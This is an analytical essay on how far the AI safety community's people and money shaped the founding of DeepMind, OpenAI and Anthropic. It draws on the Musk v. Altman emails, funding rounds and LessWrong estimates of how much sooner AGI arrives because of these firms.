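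The history of the term "AGI" partly supports Gebru and Torres. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, but it caught on after Legg suggested it to Goertzel as the title for a book published in 2007. Goertzel has called himself a cosmist, and Kurzweil is the best-known singularitarian. Kurzweil's influence on Legg is therefore evidence for Gebru and Torres's broader claim, even though it counts against the claim that Yudkowsky gave Legg the goal.

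The early AI safety community was only one part of that family, and others in it wanted AGI without sharing the community's fears. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel rejected the institute's view that building AGI without a proof of its safety would probably wipe out humanity, even though he was one of its advisers. AGI researchers also had their own conferences. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 people who attended one in 2009. Their median estimate for when AI would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was 2040. They thought that $100 billion of extra funding would bring this forward by only a few years (because of a typing error, some of them answered a question about $1 billion). Most of these people would still have been working on AGI without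 Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

The goal of building general machine intelligence is also older than most of the AI safety community. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed to study how machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked on a "General Problem Solver" a few years later. In the 1980s Newell's group built Soar, a program meant to model general intelligence, and Douglas Lenat began trying to give computers common sense. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading researcher at the Swiss institute where Legg took his doctorate, says he has wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself since he was a teenager in the 1970s.

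Gebru and Torres can reply that most AI researchers had retreated to narrower problems by the 1990s, after repeated disappointments, and that it took outside enthusiasts to revive the old ambition. Legg gave this some support when he told Patel that AGI was still a fringe term not long ago. But a goal can survive being unfashionable, and people at the fringe of a field can return to it when computers improve.

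Hassabis is the most important test because he led the company. Mallaby says Hassabis had been determined to build powerful AI since he was about 17, which would have been around 1993, seven years before the Singularity Institute opened. He was impressed by Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and took from it the idea that a big enough computer could do whatever a brain does. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* places him at Cambridge in 1994, reading Hofstadter and concluding that formal logic alone would not be enough to build intelligence. Hofstadter did not belong to the family that Gebru and Torres describe, and he later criticized Kurzweil's predictions.

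The exact age may be wrong, since people who succeed at something often remember having wanted it for a very long time. But Hassabis's choices before he met Thiel fit the story. He turned down more than a million dollars in today's money to study computer science, tried to put early AI into Elixir's games, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how brains produce intelligence.

Mallaby reasons the same way about another supposed influence, the novel *Ender's Game*. Hassabis identifies strongly with its hero, a boy who saves humanity from aliens, and he gave the book to his wife so that she would understand him better. Ferriss asked whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind without it. Mallaby said yes, because Hassabis was already about 30 when he read it. Hassabis was 34 when he went to the Singularity Summit to look for money.

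## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the AI safety community

Unlike Hassabis, OpenAI's two best-known founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, were warning the public about AGI before they decided to build it, so the community's influence on them should be easier to find.

The evidence is also better, because a lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. They are better evidence of the founders' motives than Altman's 2023 post or anything said in court, because their writers did not yet know how OpenAI would turn out. But both sides had reasons to publish some messages and not others, and the collection starts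 in May 2015, when Musk and Altman were already alarmed about AI.

### How the worry reached Musk and Altman

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, soon after it came out, and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico with AI researchers and members of the safety community, including Hassabis. Later that month he promised the institute $10 million for AI safety research.

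In a blog post that February, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. People close to Yudkowsky were advising Altman three months before Altman proposed the laboratory, whatever part Yudkowsky himself played.

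Musk gives another account of OpenAI's origin. He testified that he asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. By his account, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk said he then wondered what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source non-profit. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) dates this conversation to 2015, but Isaacson's biography places a very similar quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013.

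The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 would mean that Musk was worried before Bostrom's book came out. Hassabis, who had told him that an AI could follow people to Mars, would then be a more likely source of the worry than Bostrom. The community would still have played a part, because DeepMind had needed its contacts to get its first money, and DeepMind was what frightened OpenAI's founders. In February 2016, Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Hinton and many of the best researchers in the field, but probably nobody as open about wanting to build AGI.

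### A Manhattan Project for AI

Altman made his proposal in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, might begin "a Manhattan Project for AI" and give the technology to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

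A month later Altman proposed that a group of seven to ten people try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Altman had also been preparing a public letter calling for AI regulation, but he now thought it best to get the laboratory going before releasing it. Someone whose main aim was to slow AI down would probably have released the letter first.

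### Safety, rivalry and ambition

People came to OpenAI for at least three reasons: they feared what AGI might do, they wanted to keep it out of Google's hands, or they had the scientific ambition to build it. Much of the fear came from the AI safety community, so the community's importance depends partly on whether the other two motives would have been enough.

People who only feared AI usually gave money or campaigned, as Musk did with his $10 million and Altman did with his letter. Yudkowsky had been afraid for longer than either of them, and he regarded OpenAI's launch as a disaster. To start a new laboratory, the founders also had to believe that somebody worse was about to succeed in building advanced AI.

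That belief differed from ordinary business rivalry. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman's testimony that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think AGI could be "under the control of any one person". In September 2017, when Musk was negotiating to run a commercial version of OpenAI, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told him that the goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but added that Musk's own terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* later reported.

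Someone who fears a dictator with AGI assumes that the machine will do what it is told, whereas the AI safety community mainly feared that it would not. One can therefore worry about Google owning AGI without having read Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But one has to believe that AGI is possible and would be enormously powerful, because otherwise Google's lead in AI is no more alarming than its lead in internet search. The community had spread that belief, but so had Kurzweil and DeepMind.

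OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, gave the jury a less flattering account of Musk. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt implied that Musk became more concerned about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. OpenAI says that Musk left after he failed to get a majority of the shares and full control. Savitt's job was to discredit Musk, but the emails partly support his account. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. But Musk had also given $10 million to safety research before OpenAI existed, which gave him no control over anybody's AI.

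Ambition mattered most for the researchers. Sutskever was one of the two students who had won the ImageNet contest with Hinton, and he would surely have worked on powerful AI even if nobody had called it dangerous. But he could have done that at Google, where he already worked. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported his testimony that he turned down $6 million a year there to join OpenAI. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 each, and one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

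The mission helped make up the difference. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people, and on launch day Altman reported that recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. This does not mean that the safety community drew them to OpenAI, which was promising above all to share AI widely. Many people in the community thought that was a bad idea. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open?*, which warned that publishing everything would help a careless group build dangerous AI first. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. He also discussed the risk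 of a "hard takeoff", the community's term for a machine going very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. So he knew the community's arguments well and had made a different choice about openness.

No single motive would have been enough to produce OpenAI in December 2015. Rivalry and ambition together might have produced something like it within a few years, because some rich people distrusted Google and some researchers wanted to build AGI outside it. That organization would more likely have been an ordinary company, since investors who expect a profit are easier to find than donors.

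Musk's money was hard to replace at the beginning. When Altman and Brockman were thinking of announcing $100 million in funding, he told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others did not give, but gave much less than that. Altman testified that Musk provided 28 per cent of the non-profit's funding between 2015 and 2020, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Roytburg puts Musk's donations at $38 million or more, which would make the non-profit's total funding for the period about $136 million.

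Other support came quickly once OpenAI existed. By September 2016 Microsoft was offering it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, because Microsoft wanted more AI developers to use its cloud service. OpenAI's dependence on people who were afraid of AI was therefore greatest in the months before its launch, when a company like Microsoft had nothing yet to support.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

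Altman's email makes the usual argument for founding a safety-minded AI company, which assumes that AGI will arrive eventually. But the danger his advisers feared depends greatly on when it arrives. Even if AGI is certain to arrive by 2060, a new laboratory that brings it forward from 2045 to 2035 removes ten years in which to make it safe.

The argument therefore also needs the founders' own effect on the date to be small. How small depends on what they expect to gain. Let *q* be the chance that the careful newcomer ends up in the lead, and *b* the amount by which the risk of catastrophe falls if it leads instead of its rival. Let *d* be the number of years by which its entry brings AGI forward, and *s* the extra risk from each year lost. Finally, let *c* be the extra risk if the rival still leads but has hurried because of the competition. Entering the field reduces the total risk only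 if

*qb* > *sd* + (1 − *q*)*c*

Suppose the newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of leading and would reduce the risk by five percentage points if it did. Suppose also that each year lost adds one point, and that a hurried rival adds one point if it leads. The left side is 1.5 points and the right side is *d* + 0.7, so entering is worthwhile only if it brings AGI forward by less than about ten months. If competition did not make the rival hurry, the limit would be a year and a half. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that founders who are right about their own carefulness can still do harm if they are wrong about how much they speed up AGI. Nobody tries to estimate that effect in the published emails.

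Every group that acts on the argument that others will carry on without them makes it more convincing to the next. Altman could point to DeepMind in 2015, Anthropic's founders to DeepMind and OpenAI by 2021, and Musk to all three when he started xAI in 2023. Each was probably right about the others. But even if each of the four companies added little to the speed of a race among the other three, the four together may have added a lot, because without them there might have been no such race.

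OpenAI's founders had a good answer to this in 2015, which was that Google was not going to wait. DeepMind existed and had plenty of money, unlike the German bomb that frightened Szilard. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's running costs had been about $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting computing. That is nearly twice what the OpenAI non-profit seems to have raised in five years. A founder who thinks a Google monopoly on AGI would be a disaster may reasonably accept losing some time to prevent it.

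They also knew that a race could be dangerous. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk that same month. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with a careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

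There were early signs that OpenAI was affecting the pace of AI development. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to get its latest results. Karpathy wrote in a January 2018 message that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

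Musk also seems to have overestimated how close DeepMind was to building AGI. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, but DeepMind had not built AGI by 2019 or for years afterwards. Someone who thinks a rival is about to succeed will see little harm in speeding up development, so this mistake made the case for OpenAI look stronger than it was.

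Later events give the critics some support. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models rely on, in 2017. But Google's managers did not hurry to release a chatbot until ChatGPT showed them how popular one could be. By then, OpenAI had helped create the competition that its founders had taken for granted. This evidence is not conclusive, because Google was always responding to OpenAI from the end of 2015, and we cannot observe what it would have done alone. OpenAI's charter also did not stop the number of competitors from growing. By May 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all preparing to sell shares to the public.

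The founders did better on their other aim, which was to keep any single company from controlling advanced AI. No company does today, though in 2015 that was a serious possibility. Whether this was worth the lost time depends on whether one is more afraid of the wrong people controlling a powerful AI or of nobody being able to control it.

### What Open Philanthropy got for $30 million

Open Philanthropy began funding OpenAI after it had started. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something much broader. *OpenAI General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

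Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extremely important and have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected that being close to such a company would help it understand the field, meet leading researchers and make safety a respectable career. It discussed at some length its disagreement with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for openness, but did not ask whether the grant might speed up AI. This omission is surprising because it also noted that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art.

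Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder for him to judge it as an outsider would.

If OpenAI's non-profit raised about $136 million, Open Philanthropy supplied 22 per cent of it and Musk 28 per cent. Half of the money would then have come from two donors who said they feared AI.

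The effect of the board seat is harder to identify. In September 2017, when the founders were thinking of turning OpenAI into a company, Altman told Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis that the idea had "irked" Karnofsky. According to her note, Karnofsky had perhaps offered much more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but nobody had committed to it. OpenAI remained a non-profit for another year and a half, though Musk was also refusing to fund it as anything else. In March 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, it set up a commercial arm that limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

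Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and ABC News notes that OpenAI replaced the board that had removed him. Directors who cared about safety had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make their decision last when most of the staff threatened to leave.

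Karnofsky defends OpenAI by arguing that its likely substitute would have cared less about the risks. This is plausible if the substitute is Facebook's laboratory, whose head, Yann LeCun, thought the fear of AI taking over was absurd. But Karnofsky has not said which company he means, and his defence does not address when the technology would have been developed without OpenAI. LeCun also doubted that larger language models would lead to human-level intelligence, so a laboratory under him might have been less careful but slower to scale them up.

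His defence of OpenAI also doesn't fully justify the grant. OpenAI already existed by March 2017, so the grant should be judged against an OpenAI that had Musk and its other donors but not Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky made this distinction himself when he told Dwarkesh Patel that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. If OpenAI would have found $10 million a year elsewhere, the grant hardly sped anything up, and almost its only effect was the board seat. Brockman's email of January 2018 suggests this is about right. He had found some appetite for donations among the people he approached and a "very large appetite" for investments.

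The more serious charge is that the grant in effect endorsed OpenAI as a good place to work for people who worried about AI. People with those worries went on to build some of OpenAI's most powerful models, and their skills were worth far more to it than $30 million. But the grant was only one of several reasons for them to go there, and both Amodei and Christiano had arrived before it.

### The founders of Anthropic

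Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy when they left to start Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and on a paper about scaling laws that same year. Scaling laws predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and size.

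The group disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and had stopped trusting Altman. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that they felt he had misled them about the company's deal with Microsoft and the release of GPT-3. She thinks they also wanted more control over AI. They left in a hurry because their own scaling laws implied that competing would cost more every year. This made Altman's reasoning of 2015 more urgent: if careful people did not start a rival company soon, they would never be able to afford one.

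Anthropic's founders probably would not have had the same plan without the AI safety community, though they might still have fallen out with their boss. They built a rival instead of taking well-paid jobs at Google because they believed a company with different values could make AI safer. Dario Amodei had been close to Open Philanthropy since at least 2017 and had commented on Altman's warnings in 2015.

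The community also funded the company. Anthropic (2021) announced in May of that year that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. The other investors it named, none of them a venture capital firm, were Moskovitz, the technology executive James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism.

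Anthropic's second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million for a team of about 40 people, nearly five times as much as the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the investment. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, as did Tallinn. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, FTX paid $500 million for its stake. That is 86 per cent of the second round and 71 per cent of the two rounds combined.

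### Whether ordinary investors would have paid

Other start-ups were raising money for large language models at the time, mostly from venture capital firms with no particular interest in AI safety.

| Date | Company | Sum | Leading or best-known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Tallinn |
| September 2021 | Cohere | $40 million | Index Ventures |
| February 2022 | Cohere | $125 million | Tiger Global |
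| April 2022 | Adept | $65 million | Greylock, Addition |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | Bankman-Fried |
| May 2022 | Inflection | $225 million | Greylock and others |

Former Google researchers had helped found Cohere and Adept, and Inflection's founders included DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. Anthropic's team had at least as good a record, because some of its members had built GPT-3. Venture capitalists would therefore probably have replaced most of the money in Tallinn's round within a few months. They would probably not have replaced Bankman-Fried's round, which was more than two and a half times as large as any of the others. It seems fair to guess that Anthropic could have raised $100 million to $250 million from venture capitalists in early 2022.

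Other investors soon offered Anthropic money on Bankman-Fried's scale, however. Google reportedly invested about $300 million in late 2022, and the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023. When FTX's administrators sold its stake in 2024, a fund linked to Abu Dhabi's government bought almost $500 million of the shares, and the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity bought some of the others. The first sales brought in $884 million, and crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reported that the rest brought in another $452 million. By then, ChatGPT had made AI companies very popular with investors, so these sales are weak evidence of what investors would have done in 2021. The Google and Spark deals suggest that without FTX's money, Anthropic would have waited about a year for a comparable sum, and perhaps longer, since that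 money had paid for the models that impressed Google and Spark.

Investors who expected quick profits might also have pushed Anthropic to release a product sooner. Dario Amodei said in 2021 that the company would "concentrate on research in the immediate term", and its backers accepted that. Anthropic later said that it had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If investors had insisted on a release, Claude could have come out before ChatGPT, and the rush to build chatbots might have begun some months earlier. The community's money made Anthropic a stronger competitor, but it may also have delayed the start of the commercial race.

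The venture capitalists were interested partly because OpenAI had persuaded them, with GPT-3, that language models could make money. From the comparison with Cohere and the others, we can infer how Anthropic would have managed if Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had not invested, but not who would have financed such companies if the safety community had never existed. In that case, there might have been no OpenAI to produce GPT-3.

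Critics of Anthropic have a stronger case than critics of OpenAI in one respect. By 2021, Anthropic's backers had already watched OpenAI, a non-profit with a safety mission, take on commercial investors and release ever larger models. They then gave people who had led that work several hundred million dollars more than the market would have offered, so that they could compete with OpenAI. If the backers believed that competition was dangerous, they could have paid the same researchers to study safety without building leading models.

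Anthropic's defenders answer that some safety research can be done only on the most capable models, which no academic institute could have afforded. They also point out that OpenAI had already published its work on scaling laws and GPT-3 by 2021, so anyone with enough money could follow it. Without Anthropic, they argue, its founders would have kept working on AI. Some would have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger, and others would have gone to Google or found less patient backers. This argument is stronger for Tallinn's round, which ordinary investors would probably have matched, than for Bankman-Fried's $500 million, most of which nobody else seems to have been ready to provide in the spring of 2022.

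## How far the three firms moved the date and changed the form of AI

Most of the people who have estimated how much sooner AI arrived because of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did so in comments on LessWrong, and the numbers they discussed range from a few months to more than a decade. Knowing who funded the firms, and why, is not enough to work out the figure.

### Guesses from three months to ten years

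*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), published on 14 March 2023, includes Habryka's claim that the community had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". A reader asked him how large he meant. The reader had the impression from an earlier conversation that Habryka meant more than a decade, not 6 to 48 months.

Habryka, who evidently wrote the answer himself, said that a decade on average seemed "quite extreme". He gave about a 3 per cent chance that people close to the rationality community had brought AGI forward by more than ten years. Another reader, who was "very angry about what happened", estimated an average speed-up of around five years. Someone who had helped to revive LessWrong had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years and was surprised that anyone thought it was only five, but did not defend the higher range.

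| Who, in 2023 | Speed-up | What would be missing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | 3% chance of more than ten years | The community's influence | AGI was not certain to come soon, but ten years is extreme |
| The reader who asked him | Under four years, even with a ten-year head start | The community's influence | Late starters would have better chips |
| The angry reader | About five years on average | The community's influence | None |
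| A critic of Anthropic | Three to five months so far | Anthropic only | OpenAI released its models sooner |

All of these are personal judgements, as are the figures from the Quiet AGI thread, and nobody showed a calculation. They are also harder to check than guesses about Linux or the pill would be, because in 2023 nobody knew the date of AGI in our own history, let alone in the counterfactual one. Some of the estimates that seem to conflict are compatible, since a person could expect a shift of five years on average and still give only a 3 per cent chance to a shift of more than ten.

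The guess about Anthropic comes from an exchange with Karnofsky a few months later. The critic thought that OpenAI would have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a basic GPT-4, if Anthropic had not been close behind. Karnofsky, whose wife helped to found Anthropic, answered that it is a big leap to conclude that transformative AI will arrive some months earlier because a product did. While a finished chatbot waited for release, its makers and their main rivals, who already had plenty of money, would have kept training the next model.

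The critic replied that an early release attracts investment, researchers and orders for chips, and that these effects compound, so three months would be a minimum. This is a mistake unless competition also makes growth faster. If spending on AI triples every year, starting three months sooner means that spending reaches every later level exactly three months sooner. Karnofsky made much the same point without the arithmetic. The critic would need to show that Anthropic made spending grow faster from then on. A race between two firms might well do that, but an earlier launch date is not evidence that it did.

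Karnofsky also said that he had been more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, and that the additional harm from a careful new company seemed much lower once ChatGPT was out.

### Would cheaper chips have led someone else to try?

The reader who questioned Habryka gave the fullest case for a small effect. Computer games and large neural networks both need chips that do many simple calculations at once. The reader argued that without any AGI companies, the games industry would still have paid for better chips, and by 2023 there would have been a graphics card about as good as the real one, though with fewer circuits designed for AI. Each year more people could have afforded to try a large model, and the reader, who had done fringe AI projects for fun before turning to safety research, was almost certain of being among those who would have noticed.

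We can roughly estimate the delay from the falling price of computing power. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. A common estimate is that OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 would have cost about $5 million at 2020 prices. If nobody else would have risked more than $1 million on such a model, the price would have had to fall to a fifth, which takes 2.3 doublings, or almost six years. With a limit of $2.5 million, the wait would have been two and a half years, and with a limit of $100,000, about 14 years.

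Better methods would shorten the wait a great deal. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that had continued, the six-year wait would shrink to about 15 months. But OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors produced some of those methods, so we can't assume that a world without them would have improved as fast. The cheap-chips argument therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the delay. Most of the uncertainty is about how much money someone would have risked and how many people would have been working on the methods.

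Games also stopped being the main reason to make better chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2020, Nvidia sold $5.5 billion worth of products for gaming and $3 billion for data centres. Four years later gaming brought in $10.4 billion and data centres $47.5 billion, mostly because of the boom that followed ChatGPT. The argument that the chips would have existed anyway is therefore strong for those available to train GPT-3 but weaker for those of the late 2020s, because without the boom Nvidia and its suppliers would have had far less reason to spend so much on the later chips.

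The same reader argued that a late start would have meant faster progress afterwards, because with better chips already available, researchers could have made the easy discoveries in quick succession. A ten-year head start could then have shrunk to a lead of less than four years, but only if the late starters made the same progress more than six years faster. If getting from the first serious AGI company to AGI takes 20 years in our world, they would have to do it in under 14, which is believable. If the part that matters began with GPT-3 and takes nine years, they would have to do it in under three.

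The reader answered that progress had come mostly from trying things on bigger machines, and that few steps had depended on an earlier idea. If many steps had, the late starters would have needed nearly as long as we did. Large training runs also take time, as does building the data centres for them, whatever chips cost.

People who accept the catch-up argument sometimes also welcome the early start. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant conceded that GPT-3 had clearly brought AGI closer without any direct gain in safety, but thought it better to have such models early because society would get more time to study weak systems before strong ones arrive. This view is reasonable for someone who expects to learn safety by working with the models, but someone who thinks safety depends on theory unrelated to any particular model would see only lost time for developing that theory.

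### Who else would have bet on scaling

The case for a large effect is that chips and money were available before 2020, but hardly anyone used them to train very large language models. Five million dollars was about 2 per cent of what DeepMind had spent in 2016, and Google and Facebook could easily have afforded it. But few people with a budget believed that a program that predicts the next word would become generally useful if it were made big enough.

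One reader of the Lightcone post listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Sutskever, LeCun, Schmidhuber and Hassabis. The reader is right that they would have done AI research, but that does not show they would have paid to train a very large language model. Of these five, only Sutskever bet on such a model early, and he did so at OpenAI.

Some groups outside the three firms came close. In January 2017 *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model used only a small part of them at a time, so it needed far less computation than its size suggests. That December *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, showed that errors fall in a regular way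 as data and models grow. OpenAI's paper on scaling laws came more than two years later. The two discoveries were independent, or very nearly so, though Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and says he first noticed the pattern there.

So Manheim overstates how little interest large companies had in scaling. But Baidu did not follow its discovery with anything like GPT-3.

After OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, others quickly built larger models. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion that August, Google 11 billion in October and Microsoft 17 billion the next February. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around the beginning of 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did. But Microsoft and Nvidia announced their next record, a joint one, only in October 2021, 20 months after Microsoft's last, even though they had meanwhile seen from GPT-3 that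 the step was worth taking.

Another possible explanation for Microsoft's slowness is that it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and could use GPT-3 without building its own model. If so, OpenAI was slowing a competitor as well as showing it what to build, and Microsoft might have moved faster without it.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) examines how long other developers took to produce something like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of engineers with the necessary skills, and that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped these developers up. The dates of some of the best-known models show why it is hard to pick one as the substitute for GPT-3.

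| Developer and model | Date | Months after GPT-3 | Relation to the three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gopher | Trained by December 2020, published a year later | 7 | DeepMind is one of them |
| Huawei, PanGu-α | April 2021 | 11 | Outside, but trained on far less text than GPT-3 |
| Google, LaMDA | Announced May 2021 | 12 | Grew out of a chatbot older than GPT-3 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | 14 | Design based on GPT-3 |
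| Microsoft and Nvidia, MT-NLG | October 2021 | 16 | Microsoft was OpenAI's partner |
| Meta, OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Deliberate copy of GPT-3 |

DeepMind's seven-month gap is the shortest and the least useful here, because both models might have depended on the community. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind.

Meta's 23 months has the opposite fault. Its researchers set out to match GPT-3 using the published description of it. Without that description, even a company as rich as Meta would have taken longer. But Meta was also in no hurry, because OpenAI already had the credit for being first.

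LaMDA is the best evidence that a language model of this size would have been built anyway. Google published its predecessor, a chatbot called Meena, in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, after training it on more than two thousand of Google's own specialised processors. Meena's developers wanted to make it bigger, independently of OpenAI. But Google kept both chatbots from the public, partly because it feared what they might say. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have had a system comparable to GPT-3 by 2021 or 2022, but the public might have waited considerably longer to use one.

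It therefore seems fair to guess that, without OpenAI, models as capable as GPT-3 would have arrived one to three years later. This guess covers only one kind of model and one company. The delay to AGI would be shorter if catching up is as easy as Habryka's questioner believed, and longer if people at Google would have lost interest without a rival.

### Why rivals are so close today

The gaps between developers have since become short. In *Chinese AI Models Have Lagged the US Frontier by 7 Months on Average Since 2023*, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and US models had varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023. In October 2025 it had estimated that models anyone can download lagged the best models of any kind by only about three months on average.

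The loss of one laboratory today would matter fairly little, because another would do the same thing within the year. We can infer little from this about how much a laboratory mattered in 2020, because a follower now skips the part that was hard then.

A company without a leader to follow might take years to decide that a very large model was worth the money, but that decision takes a few weeks once someone else has built one. Followers also learn from the leader, as they did in the earlier cases, and in AI they can even train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives.

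The present leaders aren't independent of one another either. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which was itself founded in response to DeepMind. People who left one of the three firms started several of the newer companies. A small gap between OpenAI and Anthropic mainly shows that people who have built a leading model once can do it again.

Chinese laboratories are a better comparison, because most of their researchers have no such history. But they too began their serious efforts after GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and they learned from published American work. By 2023, they knew such models could be built and were working out how to catch up.

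### RLHF and the rush to sell chatbots

The community may also have moved the date through its research. RLHF is the main example because some of its inventors worried about AI risk, and because ChatGPT used it. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Christiano published the best-known early version in 2017 with co-authors including Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

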